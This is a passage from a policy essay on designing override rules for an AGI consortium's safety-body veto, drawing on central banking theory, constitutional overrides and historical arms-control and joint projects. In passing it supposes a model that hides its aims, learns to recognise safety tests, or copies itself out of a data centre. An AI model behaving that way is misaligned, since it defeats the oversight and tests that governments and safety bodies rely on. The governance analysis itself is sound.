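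That is three laws in 36 years, then six in eight years. The federal Parliament has never used the clause. Quebec, which had not agreed to the Charter, added the declaration to all its existing laws in 1982 and to nearly every new one until 1985. People learned little from the declaration because it appeared in every law. Quebec later used the clause more selectively, including for a 2019 law, known as Bill 21, that bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work.

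The declaration does not have to contain reasons. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a legislature only has to name the Charter sections it is overriding, and need not explain which right the law might violate or why the violation is justified. The clause is therefore a test of whether openness alone keeps overrides rare, and judging by the recent numbers, openness is not enough.

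Openness has sometimes led to a reversal. In November 2022 Ontario used the notwithstanding clause to impose a contract on school support workers and forbid them to strike. They walked out anyway, other unions threatened to join them, and the province repealed the law within two weeks. In 1988 Quebec had used the clause to keep its ban on English on outdoor commercial signs. A UN human rights committee found in 1993 that the ban violated freedom of expression. Quebec's declaration invoking the clause was about to expire, which forced the province to decide again, and it changed the law instead of renewing the declaration.

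Voters have been less demanding, and re-elected the governing parties in Ontario, Quebec and Saskatchewan after they used the clause. Each use that goes unpunished probably makes the next one easier, because a premier can point to earlier ones. The same could happen in a consortium, where the first override of a halt might cause an uproar but later ones might pass with a short notice based on the text of the previous one.

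Canadian legislatures have begun to use the notwithstanding clause before any court has found a violation, as Quebec did with Bill 21. The equivalent in a consortium would be for the governments to sign a statement, on the first day of a training run, saying they will override any later halt. A charter can prevent this by requiring them to respond to the findings behind the particular halt they are overriding, which they can't do before it is called.

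Canadian judges have kept some control over the use of the notwithstanding clause. In March 2025 the Supreme Court struck down Ontario's 2021 limits on political advertising by outside groups. Ontario had used the clause to protect the limits, but the Court found that they violated the right to vote, which the clause cannot override. In January 2026 the Court heard the challenge to Quebec's Bill 21. One issue was whether judges may still declare that a law violates rights when the clause keeps it in force. If they may, a legislature can still keep its law, but it has to override a stated finding against it. A safety body's right of reply would put governments in the same position.

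### When the reasons are secret

The nine states in the invented case have more secrets to protect than a finance minister who overrules a central bank. Their main reason for overriding the veto is an intelligence estimate that a rival is 90 days behind. Publishing it could expose the source and would show the rival how far behind the states think it is. Details of the model's abilities could help someone steal or copy it. Published descriptions of the safety tests could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn to recognise the tests.

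The rule might fail when governments most want an override. They could claim secrecy for a legitimate reason or to keep a weak estimate from being checked, and an outsider could not tell which.

But the public can learn that the safety body ordered a halt, which governments voted to lift it and what conditions they attached, without learning anything about the rival. A charter has four main options for the rest of the statement.

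| Option | Who sees the full reasons | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with redactions | Only those who wrote them | Never, unless somebody lifts the redactions | The governments decide what to remove |
| Show cleared legislators | A few members of each parliament | Before the restart | They may not be able to assess the evidence or speak about it |
| Show partner states | All members of the consortium | Before the restart | Partners may depend on the state that wants the override |
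| Release after a fixed term | Everyone | Years later | Too late to affect the decision |

Redaction is common in existing oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Secretary of Defense must send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year and make them public within 60 days, without any material that would endanger national security. The danger is that the people under scrutiny decide what to remove. In 2026 the Energy Department began removing information from reports about its Nevada site before giving them to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, saying the information did not concern defence nuclear facilities. The Board replied that it was important for judging whether those facilities were safe. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* that the dispute was still going on. A consortium should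 let somebody other than the signatories decide on redactions, perhaps a judge chosen with the dissenting states' help.

Reasons withheld from the public can still be given to legislators. The US Code excuses the Energy Secretary from publishing classified information, but this exemption does not cover his report to the six committees. US law on covert operations goes further. The president must approve each operation in a written finding, which can't authorise something that has already happened. In an emergency he has 48 hours to put the decision in writing. He normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary cases he can report it to only eight leaders of Congress, if he explains why he is limiting access. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, after the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran and kept the finding from Congress for about ten months.

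This shows that governments can write down reasons for urgent and highly secret decisions, but the readers may not be able to do much with them. After a secret briefing in 2003 on the government's surveillance of communications, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme went on. A legislator reading about a model that may hide its aims would struggle at least as much. Cleared legislators should therefore be able to bring technical advisers and question the safety body in private.

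Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of the nine parliaments cleared eight members, 72 legislators and their advisers would see the estimate of the rival's progress. Showing the reasons only to partner states is safer, since their governments need most of the information to vote anyway. It also lets states that voted against the override check whether the written reasons match what the majority told them before the vote. But partner governments may share the majority's interest in getting ahead, and those that depend on the United States for their defence may not voice their doubts.

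Releasing the reasons after a fixed term lets the public judge them, though late. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and the Bank of England after eight. A consortium could use a much shorter term, because an estimate of a 90-day lead loses most of its military value within a year or two, although the identity of a source may need protection for longer. Release should be automatic unless the dissenting states also agree to postpone it. Otherwise the signatories would decide, each time the date approached, whether the public could read what they had signed. If the reasons were released after two years, most signatories would still be in politics.

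## How costly an override should be

Requiring a supermajority, a waiting period and published reasons makes an override harder for the governments that want it. They need more votes, have to wait longer, and face public scrutiny that could damage their reputations.

Besides making an override harder, a vote threshold filters out some mistaken overrides, and a delay gives the safety body time for more tests. The two conditions are therefore not interchangeable, even if shortening the wait and requiring one more vote would leave an override equally hard overall.

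A 30-day delay before the vote makes an override less attractive by reducing what it can gain. A consortium that began with a 90-day lead can save at most 60 days of it. By day 31, the 30 lost days are not themselves a reason to vote no, because the governments have lost them however they vote.

Most of the theory about how high such a price should be comes from economists who study governments and central banks.

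### Why a government would tie its own hands

A commitment problem arises when a government would gain from making a promise but will later have a reason to break it, and everyone can see this in advance. The standard example is inflation. Unions and employers set wages ahead of time based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people, so a government that wants more jobs is tempted to cause extra inflation. Unions anticipate this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but employment doesn't.

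Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, use a common version of the loss function, a formula for how bad an outcome is:

Loss = (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, K is how far output normally falls short of what the government wants, u is a random shock to output, and a is the weight on inflation. A government that chooses freely each year produces average inflation of K/a. With K at 1 and a at 2, as in their numerical example, average inflation is 0.5%. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the average loss is 2.17, compared with 2.00 for a government that binds itself to zero inflation.

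The gain is small because a bound government can't respond to shocks. If the shocks are normally distributed, the government would have done better unbound in about 22% of years. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, uses a more detailed model of the economy and finds that a central bank's inability to commit does a lot of harm.

The nine states in the invented case would have a similar problem if they promised to respect halts. Other countries might rely on that promise when they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Engineers might work harder on safety if they expected an unsafe model to stay switched off. When a halt came, the nine would already have had these benefits and would be tempted to restart the run. If everyone expected them to restart it, the promise would bring few of these benefits.

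The governments might also just judge badly under pressure. Lohmann (2003) makes a similar distinction for central banks in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent ruler would face the commitment problem, while elected politicians are also tempted to boost the economy before a vote.

Haubrich and Ritter also explain why governments put off binding themselves. A government that goes without a rule this year can still commit to one next year, and in their example this option makes it prefer to stay unbound in about 30% of years. More uncertainty makes it wait longer. For the same reason, governments are slow to drop a rule they already have. Founders who plan to add a strong veto later may therefore keep postponing it, so they should probably start with one.

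### Rogoff's cautious banker

One solution is to give the decision to somebody with different priorities. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a country can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Unions then expect less inflation, so they ask for smaller wage rises. But such a banker does too little about unemployment after a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker would put a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

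Debelle and Fischer argue in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a central bank can therefore be too independent. They compare Germany, whose central bank was famously independent, with the United States. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it cut from inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8%. However, they also report that rich countries with more independent central banks generally had lower inflation without slower or more erratic growth, so the harm that Rogoff's theory predicts is hard to find in the wider data. They suspect that these countries also had more disciplined governments, which caused fewer shocks.

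A safety body resembles Rogoff's conservative central banker if its members worry more about accidents than ministers do. An absolute veto would give them full independence, even in the rare cases when their caution does the most harm.

### Lohmann's costly override

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping Rogoff's cautious banker but letting the government overrule him at a cost. The government appoints the banker, then unions and employers agree on wages. When a shock hits the economy, the banker responds by setting inflation. The government can then accept his choice, or incur the cost and set inflation itself.

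Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, restate the model and add elections. Both sides want to minimise a loss of the form

L = (y − y*)² + τπ²

where y is output, y* is the output they would like and τ is the weight on inflation. The banker's τ is larger than the government's. The price of overruling him, c, is more than zero but finite. If the banker's choice would leave the government worse off than its own choice by more than c, the government overrules him.

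The banker knows this, so he chooses the policy he likes best among those the government will tolerate. With this loss function, he has to keep inflation within √(c/(1 + τ)) of the government's preferred rate, where c is the cost of an override and τ is the government's weight, so quadrupling c only doubles the range he can choose from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government's τ is 1, the banker's is 3 and the price is 2. The banker can then differ from the government by one percentage point. The first column below gives the output shortfall with no inflation, in percentage points.

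| Shortfall in output | Inflation the government wants | Inflation the banker wants | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 12 | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The banker does as he likes in the first two cases, but in the last two he concedes just enough that the government never finds it worthwhile to overrule him.

If an override cost nothing, the banker would have to set the government's rate every time, and unions would again expect high inflation. If the cost were infinite, he would allow only 3% inflation in the last case, when the economy most needed help. A cost in between keeps him strict in ordinary years and makes him flexible in extreme ones. Walsh's standard textbook, *Monetary Theory and Policy* (2017), presents this arrangement as an improvement on Rogoff's fully independent banker. According to Mihov and Sibert,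 it also does better than an independent banker who shares the public's preferences, as long as the government can choose both the banker's caution and the cost of an override.

### Influence without an override

If Lohmann is right, a power to overrule a central bank can affect its decisions even if nobody uses it. This may be true of the unused directive powers in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

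Better evidence comes from changes in a central bank's behaviour when it becomes harder or easier to override. Lohmann (1998), in *Federalism and Central Bank Independence*, found that the German central bank behaved more or less independently depending on which parties controlled the regional governments' veto points. The regions could obstruct changes to the bank's law, so their politics affected how hard it would be for the federal government to interfere. In the United States, Lossani and colleagues cite research that finds the Federal Reserve faces more political pressure in bad times and has more freedom in normal ones. Lohmann's theory predicts this, but a central bank might also change course in a recession without any pressure.

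A safety body could give way in the same way by changing the length or conditions of a halt. Suppose its experts want 60 days to examine the suspicious model, but they expect the nine governments to accept only 30 and to override a longer halt despite the burden of doing so. They might ask for 30, and the governments would never vote on an override.

In monetary policy, a concession like this does some good. When the banker in the table sets inflation at 5% instead of 3%, he relieves most of the extra unemployment that worries the government. But a shortened halt may not provide even part of the benefit of a full one. If the tests need 60 days, 30 days of testing might reveal nothing, and the consortium would be delayed without learning whether the model is safe.

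A log of government requests wouldn't show whether the safety body had shortened a halt to avoid an override, because experts who can predict an override don't need to be asked. The charter could instead require the body to record, before it hears from any government, how long a halt the evidence justifies. If it later ordered a shorter halt, that would suggest it had given way, although new test results could also explain the change.

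### An invented example with numbers

A simple example shows how the best price depends on the governments' mistakes. All the numbers are invented.

Each time the safety body orders a halt, restarting the work has a true value v, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Staying halted is worth zero. Pressure from the race makes the governments overestimate v by 4, so they override the halt when v + 4 exceeds the penalty for overriding, c. The penalty deters them but does no other harm.

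If an override is free, governments restart whenever v is above −4, including many times when they should not. At a price of 4, they restart only when v is above zero, as they should. For prices c up to 14, the average value per halt is (100 − (c − 4)²)/40. The last column of the table adds a risk that the governments don't see, a 2% chance that each override causes a loss of 200.

| Price of an override | Halts that governments override | Average value | Average value with the hidden danger |
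|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 14 or more | None | 0 | 0 |

When the hidden danger is absent, a free override does nearly as well as one set at the best price. The danger makes a free override worse than never restarting, and it doubles the best price from 4 to 8.

An absolute veto belongs in the last row only if governments obey it. If they lose 12 points by breaking the rules, the veto works like one they can override at a loss of 12 points, and they break it in a tenth of cases. Without the hidden danger, such a veto is worth 0.9 points on average, minus the average damage from breaking it. If each break did 9 points of damage, for instance by destroying the safety body's authority over later runs, the veto would be worth nothing.

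Lohmann recommends giving institutions what German engineers call a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first under stress to protect the rest of the machine. An override could serve this purpose in a consortium, because governments that can lift a single halt have less reason to dissolve the safety body.

The example assumes that the price falls only on the governments. That might be true of political embarrassment, but a long wait can hurt everyone, for example by keeping a useful model from hospitals. If half of a price of 4 were such a loss, the rule would be worth only 1.5 without the hidden danger, less than a free override. This is a reason to build the price out of votes and exposure where possible, and to use delay mainly when the time will produce evidence. In Lohmann's theory this loss would not matter, since the banker gives way before the government overrides.

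### When a nearly absolute veto is best

In this example the best price equals the race pressure plus the expected hidden loss, which is 4 + 4 in the last column. Once the expected hidden loss reaches 10, no override is worth having, because no restart can gain more than 10. A 5% chance of losing 200 or a 2% chance of losing 500 would be enough. Someone who thinks an AGI accident could kill everyone would put the loss far above 500, so even a very small chance of it would justify an absolute veto, provided governments obeyed it.

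But this holds only if governments ignore the danger. If they counted the 2% chance when they voted, the best price would go back to 4. They are most likely to ignore it when the safety body can't describe it convincingly, or when most of the harm would fall on countries outside the consortium.

Halting may also carry a hidden danger. Suppose a less careful rival will win if the work stays stopped, which also brings a 2% chance of losing 200. The two dangers cancel out, and the best price for an override is again 4. Anyone who expects the rival to be much more reckless than the consortium should want a lower price still. If the extra 4 points that governments see in restarting are a real benefit rather than a mistake, and there is no other hidden danger, the best price is zero. Much of the disagreement about vetoes probably comes from different views of the rival.

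The safety body's record also matters. If the experts rarely stopped anything valuable, so that v ranged only from −10 to 2, an absolute veto that governments obeyed would be worth only 0.17 less than the best override price. Founders who trusted their experts that much could choose a nearly absolute veto and lose little if the founders were wrong about the hidden danger.

The founders gain nothing by setting the override cost above the cost of breaking the rules. If breaking the rules cost only 6 in a crisis, governments facing an override cost of 8 would ignore the charter. With the hidden danger, an override cost just below 6 would still be worth about 0.8, and governments would have no reason to break the rules.

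### Who makes governments pay

A charter can set the number of votes and days an override requires, but other people decide how much it damages a government's reputation. Lohmann calls this damage an audience cost. Voters can punish a government heavily by removing it, but they notice only simple events, such as the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can tell a justified exception from an excuse, but there are too few of them to swing an election. The German central bank regularly missed its published money supply target, but it explained why to the specialists who followed it, and its reputation did not suffer.

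Informed judges are useful because race pressure varies. Suppose it is zero before half the votes and 8 before the other half, with no hidden danger. The best fixed price is still 4, but the rule is then worth only 2.1, because that price blocks good overrides when there is no pressure and permits bad ones when pressure is high. If specialist judges could see the difference and charge nothing in the first case and 8 in the second, the rule would be worth 2.5 again.

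A consortium may have trouble finding either audience. Lohmann argues that the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, performs poorly partly because voters in its rich member countries pay little attention to its work. Voters might care more about AGI, but few could judge whether a test for hidden aims was faulty. The founders could help by naming in advance the outside experts who will see the evidence and comment on each override.

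### How far central banks are a guide

Central banks can usually correct their mistakes. A bank that keeps interest rates too high may cause a recession, but it can lower them at its next meeting. Svensson (2010) argues that a central bank has no reason to act before an unlikely extreme event if it will have time to respond afterwards. The argument fails if the event may do its damage before a response can take effect. A model copying itself out of the data centre is such an event, because switching off the original would not remove the copy.

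The nine states can keep a halt today and still lift it next week, but they may be unable to undo a restart. This is a reason to make overrides harder than central bank theory would suggest. A long halt could also become irreversible if the rival finished first, so the argument is strongest when the halt is short and the consortium has a long lead.

A safety body's work is also harder to judge than a central bank's. Governments publish inflation figures every month, and Walsh describes a contract that would reduce a central banker's pay or budget in proportion to inflation. In theory, this removes the temptation to inflate without preventing a response to shocks. Nobody could design a similar contract for a safety body, because nobody can count the accidents its halts prevented.

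Mihov and Sibert object that, even with central banks, no government can choose the banker's caution and the cost of an override as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. The objection applies more strongly to a consortium, which has no earlier halts to learn from. It matters less if founders only want to avoid the extremes. In the invented example, setting the cost 2 points away from the best value loses 0.1, and setting it 4 points away loses 0.4. But nobody knows how many points a two-thirds vote or a signed statement is worth.

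The people who appoint the experts may not want the right amount of caution. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, find that a strict central bank improves a government's chances of re-election, so governments prefer stricter bankers than would be best for the public. Funding states might have the opposite motive and choose lenient experts who would let the project finish early. A high override cost protects only the halts that the experts are willing to order.

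An override rule can also become stricter or looser in practice without any amendment to the charter. In Lossani and colleagues' version of the theory, an election can change how much freedom the central bank has, because a new government with different priorities tolerates different policies even if overriding the bank is just as hard as before. A consortium has nine governments, each with its own elections. After a few of them changed hands, the same two-thirds rule might restrain the funding states much more or much less than the founders intended.

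Walsh raises a more basic difficulty. A government that can't commit to low inflation may be equally unable to commit to the banker it appointed, since it will later want to dismiss him. Delegation can still help, because governments find it harder to dismiss an official in public than to change a policy quietly, and those that leave him in place may earn a reputation for keeping their word. For a consortium, this is another reason to give the experts fixed terms and to make any change to the charter in public.

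Governments may also be less willing to join if they would lose a lot by overriding a halt. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan point out in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992) that policymakers lose more when they break a stronger commitment to a fixed exchange rate, and that this is a key reason they avoid strong commitments. The nine states would have to decide whether to sign before knowing which halts they would want to lift.

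## Would funding states accept a veto they cannot override?

The usual case against an absolute veto is that no government would sign up to one. It runs as follows:

1. AGI is a core security interest.
2. States keep the last word on their core security interests.
3. The largest funder can build AGI alone.
4. The largest funder will therefore refuse to join, or will demand an override.

The conclusion could mean that the United States would insist on an override it can use alone, or that it would settle for one it can use with enough allies. Large states have usually insisted on a veto of their own in arms control, but they have sometimes accepted much less in joint projects.

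### Security as a reason to respect a halt

Forethought expects AGI to matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, with uses in intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, able to disarm every other power. A government that believes even part of this will want a say in when the project stops.

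The government would not necessarily want to lift halts. MIRI argues that building superintelligence anywhere would threaten the national security of every state. A defence minister who agreed would see the model in the invented case as itself a threat, and might be glad that somebody had stopped it. But even that minister would probably want the final decision, in case the experts were wrong and the rival was catching up.

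### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a United States plan to a United Nations commission. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, including the production of bomb material. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, calls for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He proposed removing the veto only for atomic energy. According to Time's *international faces to the sun*, delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

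The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, attacked the veto ban within days, and in July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the ban by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

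Stalin would probably have refused the Baruch Plan whatever its voting rule, so his refusal is weaker evidence than it looks that a great power will not give up the last word on its security. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's conclusion, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given it up. The plan would also have let foreign inspectors and managers into a very secretive country.

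The dispute was also about punishment, which is different from stopping dangerous work. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, the sociologist Shils, writing in 1948, points out that Gromyko conceded in December 1946 that inspection and control bodies could make some decisions by majority vote. Shils thought the Americans should have given way on the veto, because banning it would have achieved little. As the Canadian delegate had explained, using force against a great power means war whether or not it has a veto.

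A halt in the consortium punishes nobody, so governments might accept it more readily than Baruch's penalties. Still, the Soviet Union made only a narrow concession in its 1947 proposals. The control commission could set technical rules for plants, but it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto.

The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, whereas the consortium's largest funder would be ahead. The United States, which was ahead, did offer to give up its bombs, though only in stages. Shils suspected that the Americans might have pulled out once they saw what international control involved.

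Later experience with chemical weapons partly supports his view. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory. The country under inspection has no veto, and the convention's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The United States ratified the convention, but the next year Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A funding state could likewise sign a charter that contains an absolute veto, then pass a law at home that lets it override the veto.

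### What the United States accepted in Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network by itself. COMSAT, the company it set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other countries had signed anything. Forethought finds that the government chose to work with partners anyway, although they put little pressure on it. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have spoiled that victory.

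The United States agreed to share control even though it could build alone, and that ability let it set the terms. It kept a guaranteed majority but, to get a quick start, let allies block the most important decisions and later accepted a 40% cap on its votes. It had expected to lose influence in the later agreement and tried to delay that agreement for as long as possible.

A consortium could offer terms similar to Intelsat's, under which no single state can lift a halt but the United States and some of its allies can do so together. However, Intelsat had no safety body, and the American armed forces could do without it because they had their own classified satellites. If a consortium had a monopoly on AGI, its members would have no AGI of their own to fall back on.

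The United States also has less freedom to act alone on AGI than it had on satellites. The most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which makes sharing the cost more attractive. Allies could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI products or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought thinks these threats need not be very credible, because its plan would require little of the United States. Accepting an absolute veto would be a much larger concession, so the threats would have to be more credible.

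This is why Forethought lets the United States decide most questions with its own votes. *AGI and World Government* warns that pushing hard for a fully democratic global project could lead the United States to build AGI alone, which it considers much worse. Pushing for an absolute veto might do the same. But Forethought's two-thirds tests for major decisions show that it thinks the United States could let its allies block it on some of the most important questions.

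MIRI's draft agreement protects the large states more fully by letting each council member veto the technical body. Scher and colleagues explain that they wanted to centralise only what must be centralised and leave each country as much autonomy as possible. But inspectors from both countries must approve every supervised training run, so each country would apparently let its main rival block some of its runs. In return, it would get the same power over its rival, which a consortium's safety body cannot offer.

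### A regulator that ITER's members cannot outvote

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay for it together. The treaty that set it up requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety, so the French regulator can forbid the next step and the members have no vote.

The regulator used this power in 2022. It had ruled in 2013 that ITER needed its permission before assembling the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel. ITER applied in February 2021. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022), as the regulator was then called, refused for several reasons:

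- ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than its design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, and it had not finished designing the shielding.
- Its calculations for the building left out recent changes in weight and some earthquake loads. They also ignored existing defects, such as gaps between the concrete base and some of its earthquake bearings.
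- The first two sections of the steel vessel were the wrong shape, so the planned welds might not work.

The halt covered only the welding of the sections, because ITER could not easily undo a weld. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, wrote for ITER that the decision had not yet affected the schedule and that staff hoped to supply the main answers by mid-year. ITER went on to lower the first section into place in May 2022 but removed it in 2023 for repairs, according to ASN.

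The halt lasted far longer than ITER had hoped. In 2024 ITER proposed a new plan to line the vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium and to prove safety in stages, using what it learned in one stage to make the case for the next. ASN thought this suited an experiment, but warned that ITER might build something and later be unable to show that it was safe to go on. At the end of 2025, almost four years after the refusal, ITER still could not begin welding, and the regulator, renamed ASNR after a merger, expected a new application in 2026.

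Work continued despite the halt, and ITER had six of the nine sections in position by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*. In April 2026 the regulator also granted ITER's request to exempt the vessel from rules for pressure equipment. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, lists renewed trust with the regulator among the project's successes.

Governments including the United States, China and Russia have therefore lived for years with a halt they cannot lift. It is hard to tell how much the halt affected them, since ITER had to repair faulty parts anyway. They also had little reason to resist it, because nobody expects ITER to decide a war and a delay of a few months would not give any rival a decisive advantage. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, which suggests that governments do not treat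 the project as a security matter.

The veto is also less absolute for the host. The French parliament could change the law, and France belongs to the European Union, which pays nearly half the construction costs. If a consortium copied this arrangement and built its main data centre in the United States, an American agency would hold the veto and Congress could override it. The other eight governments would have no override, which might suit the largest funder.

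The arrangement did save the members' diplomats from having to design a safety body or agree on its experts, because France already had a regulator with decades of experience with nuclear plants. No country has an equally established regulator for frontier AI.

### The European Central Bank

The governments that created the euro gave up even more. The EU's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to take instructions from any government, and governments have promised not to try to influence it. They lack the power that the Canadian and Australian governments have to direct their central banks. To gain it, they would need a treaty amendment ratified by every EU member.

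Germany, the largest economy, willingly accepted an independent central bank for the euro because it already had one at home, feared inflation and wanted to bind its partners. France and several other countries had been following German interest rates for years, so a joint bank gave them a vote they had lacked. Britain and Denmark negotiated the right to stay out of the euro, and Britain kept a legal power to overrule its own central bank. So some governments will accept an absolute veto over an important policy, and others will stay out to avoid it.

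The United States has less reason than Germany had to want such a veto. With 52% of the votes, it can already stop its partners from doing most things it dislikes, so a safety body would mainly restrain the United States itself. Its leaders would want the veto only if they feared that they or their successors would act too hastily.

Even Germany kept some control. Its constitutional court approved the treaty in 1993 but reserved the right to decide whether European institutions had exceeded their powers. In May 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank had not properly justified a bond-buying programme. Unless the bank did so within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The European Central Bank supplied documents that satisfied the German parliament, and the purchases continued.

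Monetary policy also moves slowly compared with a race to AGI, and a country can survive a bad interest rate more easily than a lost war. The euro and ITER show that governments can accept a veto without an override when they expect to gain from it and can live with its mistakes. They are weak evidence of what a government would accept if it thought 30 days could decide who controls the most powerful technology.

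### Escape clauses

Research on trade treaties offers a reason to include an override even if governments might sign without one. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how hard their own industries will press for protection in future. If the treaty has no exceptions, a government under severe pressure breaks it, the other retaliates and cooperation ends. An escape clause lets the government raise tariffs for a while, if it accepts a penalty, and then return to the agreement. This makes governments more willing to sign, and the treaty survives pressure that would otherwise end it.

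Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining the consortium is worth 10 points more to a government than going alone. The government thinks there is a 20% chance of a halt that it will badly want to lift, and it would lose 100 points by obeying that halt. It joins if the expected loss is less than 10 points. Here the expected loss is 20 points, so it does not join.

| Rule | Loss if such a halt occurs | Expected loss | Does the government join? |
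|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto, which it would obey | 100 | 20 | No |
| Override at a price of 60 | 60 | 12 | No |
| Override at a price of 30 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| Absolute veto, which it would break at a cost of 40 | 40 | 8 | Yes |

The government will accept any override price below 50, so the price can be quite high. In the last row, which is more worrying, a government may sign an absolute veto because it doesn't intend to obey it. The other members can't tell from its signature whether it intends to comply.

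There is decent evidence that escape clauses help countries make commitments. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), studied anti-dumping laws, which let a government put duties on imports that foreign firms sell too cheaply. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, promised lower tariffs and charged lower ones in practice. The pattern held when the researchers tried to correct for the possibility that countries that want open trade are more likely to pass these laws.

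Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of 234 treaties and found that governments tend to add flexible terms when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. In earlier work she examined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members first agreed to a 25-year term, then made the treaty permanent in 1995 after seeing how it worked. Founders could similarly adopt an absolute veto for three years and then decide whether to keep it. But AGI might arrive during the trial, when the United States would be least willing to experiment.

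The main objection to allowing an override is that governments use the exceptions they are given. World trade rules let a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. For decades, governments rarely used this exception. In 2018 the United States cited national security to justify tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from close allies. World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States in December 2022, but it refused to remove the tariffs.

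Rosendorff and Milner would answer that this exit was too easy to use. Under the ordinary escape clause in trade law, a government must first investigate, show serious injury to its industry and set a time limit. But governments may work around a demanding clause. Before 1995, they often pressed exporters to limit their exports instead, as the United States did with Japanese cars in 1981. Funding states could similarly press a safety body to hold back its vetoes.

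### What governments had accepted by late 2026

Governments have so far accepted very few binding commitments on AI. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside tests "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines and no shared limit on risk, so no test result would require anyone to stop.

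The two countries did discuss AI when their presidents met in Shenzhen that month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that neither side put this in writing.

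Both governments could keep their promise of human control while overruling every safety expert they employ, because a decision by ministers is still human control. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026), but his request does not bind any government.

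These positions fit the argument that states will insist on having the final say, but they are weak evidence for it because no government was deciding whether to accept an actual consortium charter. MIRI observes that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis suddenly produces it, and Forethought expects countries to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close. States could become more willing to accept a veto if they fear an accident, or less willing if they fear a rival, and both fears could arise at about the same time.

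### What the smaller funders might want

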